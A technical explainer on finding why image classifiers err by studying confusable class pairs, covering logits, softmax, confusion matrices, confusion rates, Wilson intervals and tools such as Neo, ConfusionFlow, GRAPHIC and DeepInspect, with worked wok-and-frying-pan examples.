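# Error analysis through confusable class pairs in neural network classifiers

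## Classes, output neurons and the confusion matrix

Error analysis through confusable class pairs is a method for finding out why a neural network classifier makes errors. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "wok", "frying pan" or "bowl" for a photograph. A disproportionate share of its errors usually comes from a few confusable pairs, which are pairs of classes that the model mistakes for one another more often than most other pairs. A developer chooses a target class, whose errors need explaining, and finds the classes that the model most often confuses with it. They then examine the images involved, and the parts of the network that respond to them, until they have an explanation that suggests a change to the labels, the data or the training. Most published work on the method concerns image classifiers.

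### From an image to a prediction

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Layers of artificial neurons transform those numbers. Each neuron computes a single value, its activation, from the values in the layer before it. Neurons between the image and the output are hidden units, and after training many of them respond to some feature of the input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) mapped such features in InceptionV1, an image network of the 2010s, and found patterns of activation for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears, plants and watery backgrounds. It also estimated which class each pattern most supported, though only by a linear approximation. Water tends to appear in photographs of boats and seabirds, though it is not part of either.

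In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, the last hidden layer consists of feature maps, each recording how strongly one feature is present at each position in the image. The network has to turn these maps into a score for each class. Older designs joined all the map values into one long vector and passed it through several densely connected layers, which tended to overfit (to do well on the training images and worse on new ones). *Network In Network* (2013) proposed averaging each map instead. Averaging has no parameters to train, and it discards position, so a wok on the left of a photograph gives much the same result as one on the right. The 2013 design had one map for each class and fed the averages directly into the final probability calculation. Many later networks kept the averaging and added a layer of weights after it, so that every feature can count for or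 against every class.

That layer holds the output neurons, one per class. The value an output neuron gives is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Writing h(1), h(2) and so on for the activations of the last hidden units, the score for "wok" is

logit(wok) = w(1, wok) × h(1) + w(2, wok) × h(2) + … + b(wok)

where each w is a weight that training has set and b is a constant for the class. A hidden unit with a large positive weight raises the wok score whenever it is active; one with a negative weight lowers it.

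The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

probability(class j) = exp(logit j) / sum of exp(logit k) over all classes k

Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* explains the name "softmax". Picking the largest score is a "winner-take-all" operation, and softmax is a smooth version of it that keeps the scores in the same order but makes the outputs positive and sum to one. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 21%, 69% and 10%. The prediction is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

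Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and the gap between any two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The chicken's logit exceeds the cat's by 1.2, so chicken is e to the power 1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable. This is what makes a pair of classes a convenient thing to study. Suppose a photograph of a wok produces logits of 2.0 for wok, 2.5 for frying pan and 0 for bowl. Softmax gives 36%, 59% and 5%, and the model predicts frying pan. The whole mistake lies in a gap of half a point between two output neurons, and that gap breaks down into contributions from individual hidden units:

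logit(pan) − logit(wok) = [w(1, pan) − w(1, wok)] × h(1) + [w(2, pan) − w(2, wok)] × h(2) + … + b(pan) − b(wok)

A unit that supports both classes equally adds nothing to the sum, however active it is. For example, a unit that responds to round metal objects may help a lot to rule out "bowl of soup" or "spaniel" without helping to distinguish a wok from a frying pan.

Training already works on such gaps, usually by adjusting the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. The adjustment for each logit depends on the predicted probability minus the target, which is one for the labelled class and zero for the rest. In Dive into Deep Learning's example, where chicken is the correct class, the differences are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. A training step therefore pushes the chicken logit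 up, and pushes the cat logit down about twice as hard as the dog logit. The wrong class with the highest predicted probability always gets the strongest downward push. If a confusion remains after training, more of the same training may not remove it, because training has already pushed hardest against that wrong class, at least on the training images.

A softmax probability of 90% does not necessarily mean that the model is right nine times in ten. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor changes the model's confidence without changing its predictions, so how often it is right at a given confidence has to be measured on fresh data. Softmax also makes the class probabilities sum to one, which assumes that each image belongs to exactly one class. For images that belong to more than one, such as a photograph of a wok next to a frying pan, the textbook recommends a separate yes-or-no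 output for each class.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that shows, for each true class, how often the model predicted each class. The table comes from research on hearing. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had listeners write down which of 16 consonants they heard through noise or filters. They tallied the consonants spoken against those written down and called the tallies "confusion matrices".

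To build a confusion matrix, the developer runs the classifier on labelled images it did not train on and counts how often each label occurs with each prediction. The matrix below is an invented example for a model with three classes, tested on 400 images.

| True class | Predicted wok | Predicted frying pan | Predicted bowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 78 | 18 | 4 | 100 |
| Frying pan | 12 | 180 | 8 | 200 |
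| Bowl | 3 | 2 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 93 | 200 | 107 | 400 |

Rows hold the true classes and columns hold the predictions. IEEE's *Confusion matrices* uses the same layout. Some publications swap the two, which reverses the meaning of every cell off the diagonal, so it is worth checking which layout a publication uses. The diagonal cells (78, 180 and 95) count the correct predictions.

When wok is the target class, its row shows what the model mistakes woks for. Of 100 woks, the model classified 18 as frying pans and 4 as bowls. The confusion rate is the share of examples of one class that the model predicts as another. It is calculated by dividing a cell by its row total, so the rate from wok to frying pan is 18%. In *Consonant recognition and the articulation index*, Allen (2005) converted the hearing data the same way. At one noise level, 43 of the 230 responses to a spoken /pa/ were /ta/,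 a rate of about 19%.

The wok column shows what the model mistakes for woks. The model predicted "wok" 93 times and was wrong 15 times, on 12 frying pans and 3 bowls. If someone searched a photo library for woks, errors in this column would appear as wrong results, while errors in the wok row would be woks missing from the results.

The confusion rate for a pair of classes can differ by direction. The classifier labels 12 of 200 frying pans as woks, a rate of 6%, and 18 of 100 woks as frying pans, a rate of 18%. The raw counts make these rates look closer than they are, because the test set has twice as many frying pans as woks. In the hearing data, the two directions were close enough that Allen averaged them for most of his analysis. Averaging here would give 12% and hide the difference.

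Columns need more care than rows because their contents depend on how many examples of each class are in the test set. If there were 2,000 frying pans instead of 200, and the same model still mistook 6% of them for woks, the wok column would contain 120 frying pans and only 78 real woks. Column totals can also mislead, because errors can cancel out. The model predicted "frying pan" 200 times, which matches the number of frying pans in the test set, but it misclassified 20 frying pans and labelled 18 woks and 2 bowls as frying pans.

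### Systematic failures and isolated mistakes

A systematic failure is an error that recurs on inputs sharing some property. An isolated mistake, such as misclassifying one badly blurred photograph, tells a developer nothing about how the model will handle the next photograph. The difference matters because a systematic failure will happen again on new images of the same kind, and one change may remove many errors at once.

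Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are concentrated in one pair of classes or spread evenly. The model above got 353 of 400 images right, or 88.25%. A second model could get the same total with 84 woks, 184 frying pans and 85 bowls right, and with 7 or 8 errors in each of the six cells off the diagonal. Confusion between wok and frying pan accounts for 30 of the first model's 47 errors and 16 of the second's, so only the first model's developer has an obvious place to begin.

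Miller and Nicely made this complaint about speech research seventy years ago. The field reported the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly, which treats every error as equivalent. Their own measurements showed differences between errors that this percentage misses. Confusions fell into consistent patterns when they added noise or cut out the high frequencies, but scattered almost at random when they cut out the low frequencies. Their evidence comes from human listeners, but the percentage correct is calculated the same way for neural networks.

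One proposed remedy is to merge the classes suspected of forming a group and compute the score again. Merging "wok" and "frying pan" raises the first model's accuracy from 88.25% to 95.75%, so confusion between these two classes accounts for 7.5 percentage points of its error. The same merger raises the second model's accuracy by only 4 points.

An uneven row is a reason to suspect a systematic failure, especially if chance would rarely produce it. The model misclassified 22 woks, 18 as frying pans and 4 as bowls. If each error had been equally likely to go to either class, at least 18 would go to frying pan about once in 460 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. The bowls, with 3 errors one way and 2 the other, support no conclusion.

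However, a large cell doesn't explain the errors it counts. It shows that when the model misclassifies a wok, it often predicts frying pan, but not what the 18 images have in common. Perhaps most of them show the wok from directly above, where its depth isn't visible. Perhaps several have the wrong label and the model was right. Or the errors may be unrelated, apart from the fact that woks look like frying pans. The counts are the same in all of these cases, so someone has to look at the images to find out. A systematic failure can also be hard to see in the matrix if, for instance, the model does badly on all dark photographs and those errors are spread thinly over many cells.

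### The steps of the analysis

Parts of the procedure appear in recent work on how well a network separates classes internally. *ChannelExplorer* (2026) lists benefits of such work, including identifying, layer by layer, which classes are hard to distinguish, exposing mislabelled samples and indicating where to retrain. A full analysis of confusable pairs has six steps, and their order matters.

1. Select the pairs. The developer computes the confusion matrix on images that the model did not train on and ranks the pairs, by confusion rate or by some other formula.
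2. Sort them by cause. Wrong labels, photographs that contain both objects and classes that people cannot tell apart either all produce large cells, and changing the model is the wrong response to most of them.
3. Inspect what remains. This means looking at the confused images side by side with correctly classified ones, and comparing the weights and hidden activations that feed the two output neurons.
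4. Test the suspected cause. If a long handle seems to push woks towards "frying pan", the developer can remove the handle from the picture, or suppress the hidden unit that responds to it, and see whether the gap between the two logits shrinks.
5. Repair the labels, the data or the training, according to what the test showed.
6. Measure again, on images that played no part in choosing the repair, and over the whole matrix. A change that moves 10 woks out of the frying pan column may also move 20 frying pans into the wok column.

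## Measuring which classes a model confuses

To rank the pairs, a developer needs one number for each. A confusion matrix yields several candidates, and which pair ranks worst can depend on the one chosen.

### Rates, shares and averages

One is the confusion rate, a cell divided by its row total:

rate(a → b) = images of a predicted as b / all images of a

Dividing the same cell by its column total gives the share of b predictions that are really a:

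share(a → b) = images of a predicted as b / all predictions of b

The wok matrix gives these values:

| True class → prediction | Errors | Confusion rate | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok → frying pan | 18 | 18% | 9% |
| Frying pan → wok | 12 | 6% | 13% |
| Wok → bowl | 4 | 4% | 4% |
| Bowl → wok | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| Frying pan → bowl | 8 | 4% | 7% |
| Bowl → frying pan | 2 | 2% | 1% |

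The confusion rate is higher for woks mistaken for frying pans than for frying pans mistaken for woks. The order reverses when errors are measured as a share of each class's predictions, because 13% of "wok" predictions are actually frying pans and only 9% of "frying pan" predictions are actually woks.

The reversal comes entirely from the extra frying pans in the test set. With 100 of each class and the same confusion rates, woks would make up 16% of the "frying pan" predictions and frying pans 7% of the "wok" predictions, so both measures would agree. Such a share is therefore useful only if the test set has roughly the same mix of classes as the data the model will be used on.

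When some classes are much larger than others, raw counts can hide a confusion altogether. *Neo* (Görtler, Hohman and colleagues, 2022) describes a confusion-matrix tool built at Apple and tries it on a model that identifies the parts of a phone screen. Text and icons made up about three quarters of some 80,000 elements, and their counts dominated the display. Accuracy for "selected checkbox" rounded to 100%, because it also counts as correct every piece of text that the model did not call a checkbox. Dividing each row by its total showed that the model recognised only 42% of the selected checkboxes and confused some of them with icons.

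Many methods need a single number for each pair, whatever the direction. The usual choice is the symmetric average:

average(a, b) = [rate(a → b) + rate(b → a)] / 2

This gives 12% for wok and frying pan, 3.5% for wok and bowl, and 3% for frying pan and bowl. Raw counts would reverse the order of the last two, with 7 errors between wok and bowl and 10 between frying pan and bowl.

*Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) uses the symmetric average to group gestures. It subtracts the average from one to get a distance, then builds a tree in which the gestures most often confused with each other join first. It also removes the "non-target" class before calculating the rates, which changes them slightly. For example, if the wok matrix had no bowl column, the rate from wok to frying pan would be 18 out of 96, or 18.75%.

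Averaging the two directions of a confusion does the most harm when the confusion runs only one way. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case at an earlier layer of an image network. Flatfish were often mistaken for men there, but not the reverse, and many of the flatfish photographs showed an angler holding the catch. Averaging the two rates would halve the flatfish-to-man rate and remove the clue that the problem lies in the flatfish images.

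### Counting near misses

All of these measures use only the model's final prediction. A soft confusion rate uses its probabilities instead:

soft rate(a → b) = mean probability given to b over all images of a

Suppose the model gives "frying pan" probabilities of 59%, 45%, 40% and 4% to four photographs of woks, and misclassifies only the first. The ordinary confusion rate is 25%. The soft rate, which averages the four probabilities, is 37% because the model came close to misclassifying two more. The soft rate therefore also counts correct predictions, which helps when a class has few test images and even fewer errors.

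However, soft rates depend on how confident the model is. Doubling all the logits for the wok photograph in the previous section would raise the probability of "frying pan" from 59% to 73% without changing the prediction. Two models can therefore make exactly the same errors but have different soft rates, so comparing models by soft rate requires first checking that each model's confidence matches how often it is right.

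Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, average the softmax outputs of correctly classified training images to get a typical output for each class, and refine these averages by clustering. For each pair of classes a and b, they find the test image of class a whose output is closest to the typical output for b. The smaller that distance, the more likely they rate the confusion. They tested this on handwritten digits, with 12 kinds of distortion at 10 strengths. Because each cell of the matrix depends on a single image, one mislabelled digit could make a pair look very confusable. A mean over all the images is less sensitive to such errors.

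### Images with several labels

For models that can give an image several labels, *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) counts two classes as confused when the model predicts both but only one is present. It calculates the rate of this error separately for images with the first class but not the second and for images with the second but not the first, then averages the two rates. If the model predicts both objects in 30 of 200 photographs of a keyboard without a mouse, and in 5 of 100 photographs of a mouse without a keyboard, the rates are 15% and 5% and the score is 10%.

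This only works if the test set has enough images of each object without the other. Keyboards and mice usually appear together, so the pairs most at risk of this error may also have the fewest images on which to measure it.

Another option is to treat every combination of labels as a separate class and build an ordinary confusion matrix. Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025), in *MLMC*, did this for classifiers that assign up to seven labels to short sound recordings. Of the 128 possible combinations, 80 occurred in the correct labels or the predictions, which made a matrix of 6,400 cells for 816 recordings. Errors involving any one label were scattered over many cells, and few cells could hold more than one or two recordings.

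### Sampling error

Large single-label datasets have a similar problem. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50 validation images per class and 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. If a model predicts "frying pan" for 5 of the 50 woks, the measured confusion rate is 10%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For a measured rate p on n images, its limits are

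[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 5 errors in 50, the interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Even an empty cell is weak evidence, since no errors in 50 images is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. In the wok matrix, the intervals are 12% to 27% for woks mistaken for frying pans and 3% to 10% for the reverse. They do not overlap, so the difference between the two directions is unlikely to be chance.

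These intervals are for pairs chosen in advance. Choosing a pair because it has one of the highest rates in the matrix favors pairs whose measured rate is high partly by chance. For example, suppose a model is 80% accurate on ImageNet and each class has ten lookalikes that each receive 2% of its images. There are then 10,000 confusable pairs with the same true rate, an average of one error in 50 images. The chance that any given pair shows five or more errors is about 0.3%, so about 32 pairs will have a measured rate of at least 10%. Those pairs would fill the top of the ranking even though their true rate is the same as that of the other 9,968, and on 50 new images per class they would average one error each.

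A stricter test can allow for the number of comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs. The result depends heavily on the baseline the developer chooses. If the baseline assumes that errors fall evenly on all 999 wrong classes, 4 errors in 50 are enough for a pair to stand out among 999,000. But passing that test means little, because a model is expected to mistake woks for frying pans more often than for spaniels. To stand out among the 10,000 equally confusable pairs in the example, a pair would need 9 errors in 50, a measured rate of 18%, so a real but moderate confusion would usually fail the test.

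Training also adds chance variation, because the same network trained from two random starting points makes somewhat different errors. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a network 500 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracies around 90.5% and 91% were about equally common. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of runs on the same dataset that differed by more than one percentage point, but argued that this was almost entirely noise from the limited size of the test set, so the run that scored higher was not a better network.

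Both results concern overall accuracy. A single cell contains far fewer errors than the whole matrix, so it should vary proportionally more from run to run. Averaging a cell over several runs reduces this variation and shows whether a confusion comes from the dataset and model design or from one trained network. An error that other runs do not share still matters, though, to a developer who has to repair that particular network.

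Repeated runs cannot correct for an unlucky choice of test images. If the 50 woks include an unusual number photographed from above, every run may get the same ones wrong, so ten runs on 50 images are not as good as one run on 500. Only new images solve this, and although collecting them for every class would be expensive, a developer can do it for the few classes on the shortlist. With 400 woks and the same measured rate of 10%, the interval narrows to between 7% and 13%.

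New test images can also show that a model confuses two classes more often than the original test set suggested. *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) compared a network's errors on the original CIFAR-10 test set with its errors on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images from the same classes. The network confused cars and trucks about twice as often on the new images, while confusion between the other pairs changed little. The difference lasted throughout training, but this is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because every measurement used the same images and the new set was considerably smaller.

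### Choosing pairs to inspect

The simplest selection rule is to take the top k pairs, where k is the number the developer has time to examine. This rule always returns k pairs, even if they rank highly only by chance. When classes have different numbers of test images, ranking by the lower end of the Wilson interval avoids favouring small classes with a few unlucky errors. On ImageNet, ranking this way would leave the order unchanged because every class has the same number of test images.

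Ranking pairs gives different results from ranking classes. Hinterreiter and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-100. The ten classes with the lowest F1 scores (which combine the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right) included bears, otters, rabbits and seals, as well as boys, girls and babies. The animals' errors were spread over many other classes, while the children were mostly confused with one another. When they instead took the ten largest off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix, boy and girl stayed on the list, along with three kinds of tree and four kinds of flower. A developer who wants a pair to investigate should therefore rank cells, since a class can do badly without being confused mainly with one other class.

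A threshold can select every pair with an unusually high score for the model, rather than a fixed number of pairs. Tian and colleagues flag pairs whose score is more than one standard deviation above the mean. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 classes, this selected 178 of 3,160 unordered pairs. On ImageNet, their results imply about 6,500 pairs, far too many to inspect by hand. Nearly all cells in such a large matrix are empty, so the mean and standard deviation are close to zero, and one or two misclassified images may be enough to pass the threshold. The rule is better suited to estimating how many pairs are confused, or to checking an automatic detector, than to choosing which pairs to inspect.

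A developer who already has a working model may care most about the pairs that a new model confuses more often. Görtler and colleagues suggest subtracting the old model's confusion matrix from the new one's and looking for the largest changes. Comparing the two models' predictions image by image is better, since both can run on the same images. Suppose the old model mistook 3 of 50 woks for frying pans and the new one mistakes 8, having fixed one of the old errors and added six. If each of these seven changes were equally likely to be a fix or a new error, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight. The rise from 6% to 16% therefore does not prove a regression, especially when the developer found it by searching thousands of cells.

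Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Sikar and colleagues point out that classifying a malignant tumour as benign can delay vital treatment, while the opposite error usually leads to anxiety and unnecessary procedures. A ranking can account for this by multiplying the expected number of each kind of error by a weight for its harm. For example, if 100 of 1,000 scans show malignant tumours, a model that misses 2% of those and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest will miss 2 tumours and raise 90 false alarms. If a missed tumour counts as 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the missed tumours score 200 and the false alarms 90.

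Weighting confusions by harm requires directed rates, because the symmetric average treats errors in both directions as equally harmful. Weighting also magnifies sampling error. Two missed tumours in 100 are compatible with a true miss rate from 0.6% to 7%, and with a harm weight of 100, that uncertainty determines the ranking. For a rare and dangerous confusion, collecting more test images of the relevant class may be the most useful first step.

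### Tools for large and nested matrices

A confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has a million cells, too many to read on a screen. Görtler and colleagues note that errors are even harder to see when the model is good, because the values on the diagonal become so large that the remaining errors barely show beside them. Their tool, Neo, can leave the diagonal out of the colour scale, and it marks empty cells separately.

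Neo handles large confusion matrices mainly by nesting labels. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy, so the tool can start with a few broad groups and let the user open one at a time. Closing a group adds up its rows and columns, so the diagonal counts any confusion between its members together with correct predictions. In a trial on an ImageNet classifier, opening the group of geological forms showed that the model confused lakesides and seashores with each other, and also with sandbars and promontories, which are in other branches of the hierarchy.

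Confusions across branches are easy to miss because the hierarchy reflects how people sort things, and the model may sort them differently. On CIFAR-100, Hinterreiter and colleagues found that streetcars were more often confused with buses than with the vehicles in their own official group. Fröhlich and colleagues found only a weak match between the dataset's official groups and their network's confusions. Their 2026 tool, GRAPHIC, builds groups from the errors. It draws each class as a point and each confusion rate as an arrow, whose direction keeps one-way confusions visible. It then searches for groups of classes with more confusion among them than expected from their totals. In a trained network, trees formed one such group and people another.

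GRAPHIC can also show at which stage of the network a confusion occurs. It trains a simple linear classifier on the activations of a hidden layer and builds a confusion matrix from that classifier's predictions. Repeating this during training showed that the errors of a barely trained network are a poor guide to which classes are confusable. After one pass through the data, the network predicted a few classes, such as "computer keyboard" and "sea", for many images, and which classes it favored depended on the order of the training images.

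ConfusionFlow shows how confusions change during training by replacing each cell of the confusion matrix with a small chart of errors over time, with one line or coloured strip per model. On CIFAR-100, this revealed that some tractors and buses were misclassified as rockets only after the network had trained for too long. Because the charts take up space, the tool works best with up to about 15 classes, or 20 at most, so users have to select or merge classes first in datasets with more. Its relative values divide each count by the size of the whole test set, so they are not confusion rates and can understate errors in small classes.

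There is little evidence that any of these tools helps developers find confusions faster. For Neo, Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 people at Apple who work with classifiers. Nine had nested labels and 11 had data with several labels per item, neither of which ordinary matrices support. This establishes a need for such a tool, but the only evidence that Neo meets it is three worked examples by its designers. In a case study by ConfusionFlow's designers, collaborators used the tool to compare ways of choosing handwritten digits for labelling. They found it easy to use and noticed, for instance, that confusion between 7 and 9 grew under one strategy, but no one did the same task without the tool. For GRAPHIC, Fröhlich and colleagues had 31 people label images of men, women and children, but this tested whether those classes are ambiguous, and none of the participants used GRAPHIC to analyse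 a model.

Doknic and colleagues compared the two approaches directly with six participants. Each answered five questions about sound classifiers using a confusion matrix in a spreadsheet, and five using MLMC, which replaces the matrix with charts of scores for each label. Half started with the spreadsheet and half with MLMC. With the spreadsheet, participants took about 23 minutes on average and together gave 19 correct answers out of 30. With MLMC, they took under 3 minutes and gave 29. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with six people, but the spreadsheet held the 80-by-80 matrix of label combinations, which is especially awkward to use. The questions also covered only the best classifier, the most similar classifiers and the labels with the most errors, not which labels a classifier confuses with each other.

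## Finding confusable classes from activity inside the network

Building a confusion matrix takes labelled images, and someone who receives a trained model may have none from the setting where the model will run. Tian and colleagues designed a testing tool, DeepInspect, for that situation. To find confusable pairs, it looks for classes that activate almost the same neurons, on the assumption that the model has not learned to distinguish them. Fröhlich and colleagues' tool, GRAPHIC, also uses hidden activations, but it needs labels and counts errors instead of measuring similarity.

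### Comparing how often neurons fire

DeepInspect runs the model on a collection of images and groups them by predicted class, so it needs no true labels. The rest takes four steps:

1. For each image, record which neurons have an activation above 0.5. These neurons "fire".
2. For each predicted class, calculate how often each neuron fires:

   P(i | a) = images predicted as a on which neuron i fires / all images predicted as a

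3. For each pair of classes, calculate the Euclidean distance between their two lists of probabilities:

   distance(a, b) = √(sum over all neurons i of [P(i | a) − P(i | b)]²)

4. Flag every pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the mean distance.

Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, which respond to round metal shapes, long handles and deep sides. If their activations on one photograph are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the first and third fire. Over all the photographs, the neurons might fire this often:

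| Predicted class | Round metal | Long handle | Deep sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Frying pan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bowl | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The distance between wok and frying pan is √(0² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Wok and bowl are 0.72 apart, and frying pan and bowl are 1.04 apart. The mean distance is 0.755 and the standard deviation is 0.223, so the cutoff is about 0.53. DeepInspect would flag only wok and frying pan.

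The lists are much longer for a real network, since Tian and colleagues counted 26,560 neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Each neuron needs a separate probability because two classes can activate equally many neurons without activating the same ones. Neuron coverage, an older measure from software testing, is only the share of all neurons that a set of images activates. The difference in coverage was small or negligible for 79% of class pairs on COCO and 58% on CIFAR-100, so coverage is of little use for telling which classes a network separates.

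The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the results changed little between 0.4 and 0.75. At 0.25, many more neurons fired for every class and the lists became more alike. DeepInspect then found only 20% of the truly confused pairs on COCO, down from 78%, though its results on CIFAR-100 were less sensitive to the threshold.

Because images are grouped by predicted class, a photograph of a wok that the model labels "frying pan" counts towards the frying pan's probabilities, and nothing marks it as an error. The distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether woks are mistaken for frying pans more often than the reverse.

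### How well the distances predict confusion

Checking DeepInspect's predictions requires labels. Tian and colleagues counted a pair as truly confused if its confusion score was more than one standard deviation above the mean. On COCO, 178 pairs met this threshold. They calculated precision, the share of flagged pairs that were truly confused, and recall, the share of truly confused pairs that DeepInspect flagged. They also calculated precision for only the closest 1% of pairs.

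| Dataset | Flagged pairs that were truly confused | Precision | Recall | Precision, closest 1% | Precision, closest 1% by weight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 138 of 394 | 35.0% | 77.5% | 100% | 83.9% |
| COCO with gender labels | 139 of 425 | 32.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 206 of 790 | 26.1% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 44.9% |
| imSitu | 48 of 106 | 45.3% | 16.5% | 62.0% | not reported |
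| ImageNet | 4,014 of 73,971 | 5.4% | 61.7% | 21.5% | 31.9% |

The imSitu dataset contains photographs of activities, and the test used 100 of its most frequent labels. The last column is for a rival method explained below.

All of these results beat random selection, which had a precision of about 6% on COCO and 1% on ImageNet. At the standard cutoff, though, roughly two thirds of the pairs flagged on COCO were false alarms. The closest 1% of pairs contained no false alarms, but this was only 31 pairs, so it missed 147 of the 178 truly confused pairs.

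The abstract gives an average precision of 72.6% for confusion errors. That figure is the mean of the five results for the closest 1%:

(100 + 100 + 79.6 + 62.0 + 21.5) / 5 = 72.6

At the standard cutoff, the same five settings average 28.9%. The mean also weights every setting equally, although ImageNet supplied 97% of the pairs and two of the five settings are versions of COCO. Pooling the pairs gives 1,206 correct out of 5,157, or 23%. Someone with a thousand-class model should expect a result closer to ImageNet's than to the headline figure.

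Tian and colleagues attribute the weak ImageNet result to the dataset's complexity, which makes the network's representation of each class less accurate. Sampling error in the list of truly confused pairs may also have contributed, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the rival method did better when scored against the same list.

That method compares the weights of the output neurons. Tian and colleagues adapted it from MODE, an earlier tool for debugging networks. For each class, they took the list of weights leading from the last hidden units to its output neuron, and measured the distance between the lists. The reason this might work follows from the formula for the gap between two logits, which multiplies each difference in weights by an activation and adds up the results. The size of the gap therefore has an upper limit:

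|logit(pan) − logit(wok)| ≤ distance between weight lists × √(sum of h(i)²) + |b(pan) − b(wok)|

If two classes have nearly identical weight lists, their logits stay close on every image unless the activations are very large or the constants differ. Comparing the lists requires no images, so it takes very little computation.

Neither method is consistently better. Weight vectors had higher precision among the closest 1% of class pairs on ImageNet, but did much worse on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on COCO. DeepInspect may have done worse on ImageNet because it gives every neuron equal weight, including thousands in early layers that respond to edges and textures and may have little effect on the choice between two classes. No experiment tested this explanation, and it would not account for DeepInspect doing better on the other two datasets.

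Tian and colleagues also tested DeepInspect on three small networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. The networks used CIFAR-10, which has only 45 pairs of classes. Of the five truly confused pairs in each network, DeepInspect found four in the first, three in the second and all five in the third. All three networks confused cats with dogs, birds with deer, and cars with trucks. Tian and colleagues conclude that the training data causes these confusions. The repetition suggests that the confusions aren't specific to one network, but it doesn't show whether they come from a flaw in the data or from the resemblance between classes such as cats and dogs.

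The same distances can show whether a third class is closer to one member of a pair than to the other. For classes a and b and a third class c, DeepInspect calculates:

bias(a, b, c) = |distance(c, a) − distance(c, b)| / [distance(c, a) + distance(c, b)]

One imSitu model often classified men holding babies as women, and its "baby" class was much closer to "woman" than to "man". The bias between two classes relative to a third is the difference between their distances to the third class, divided by the sum of those distances. Distances of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, give a bias of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. When Tian and colleagues ranked pairs by their average bias over all third classes, the precision in the top 1% ranged from 52% to 84%. A high bias is not necessarily a fault. One of the highest values on ImageNet was for Eskimo dogs and rapeseed relative to Siberian huskies, but huskies should be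 closer to Eskimo dogs than to rapeseed because both are sled dogs.

### Confusion matrices for hidden layers

The linear classifier from which GRAPHIC builds a hidden layer's confusion matrix is often called a probe. The network stays fixed while the probe learns to predict classes from the layer's activations h:

probabilities = softmax(W × h + b)

This is the same calculation that the output layer performs, but applied earlier in the network. Fröhlich and colleagues train the probe on 80% of the training images, then count its errors on the other 20% and on the validation images.

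Training the probe on the true labels shows how well a linear boundary can separate the classes at that layer. Training it on the network's own predictions instead makes it imitate the network, including its mistakes. Fröhlich and colleagues preferred this second version for studying what the network had learned. In both cases, the rows of the resulting matrix are the true classes.

Comparing the two versions at the last hidden layer could help locate a fault. If a probe trained on true labels separates woks from frying pans but the network does not, the layer contains the necessary features and the output weights use them badly. If the probe also fails, the features may be missing or the labels may be wrong. In the trained ResNet-50, such a probe ended with about the same overall accuracy as the network, so the output weights were probably not the main problem, although individual pairs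 could still differ.

Most of the experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 for 71 epochs, or passes through the data, with probes at four depths. The one-way confusion of flatfish with men was clearest at the second depth, where flatfish joined the same group as the classes of people, and was weak enough to overlook by the last layer. The later layers had evidently learned to distinguish most of the flatfish from the anglers in the photographs, so a developer who looked only at final errors might never have examined the flatfish images. Other researchers had already reported the problem with these photographs, so the result is a successful check of GRAPHIC against a known flaw, not a new discovery.

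The last layer showed strong confusion from maple to oak, and weaker confusion in the other direction. Many of the maples had red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks were green. Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured five photographs of each tree in an image editor. Three maples lost their correct label when turned green, two to "oak" and one to "willow". The network had called a fourth maple an oak, but classified it correctly after it was given autumn colours. The fifth was already classified correctly, and its probability rose only from 14.6% to 15.7%. Two of the five recoloured oaks became "maple", and the other three kept their label but were rated more likely to be maples than before. These changes are consistent with the network relying on leaf colour, which would be a spurious feature here. Ten hand-edited images are too few to say how much of the confusion it causes.

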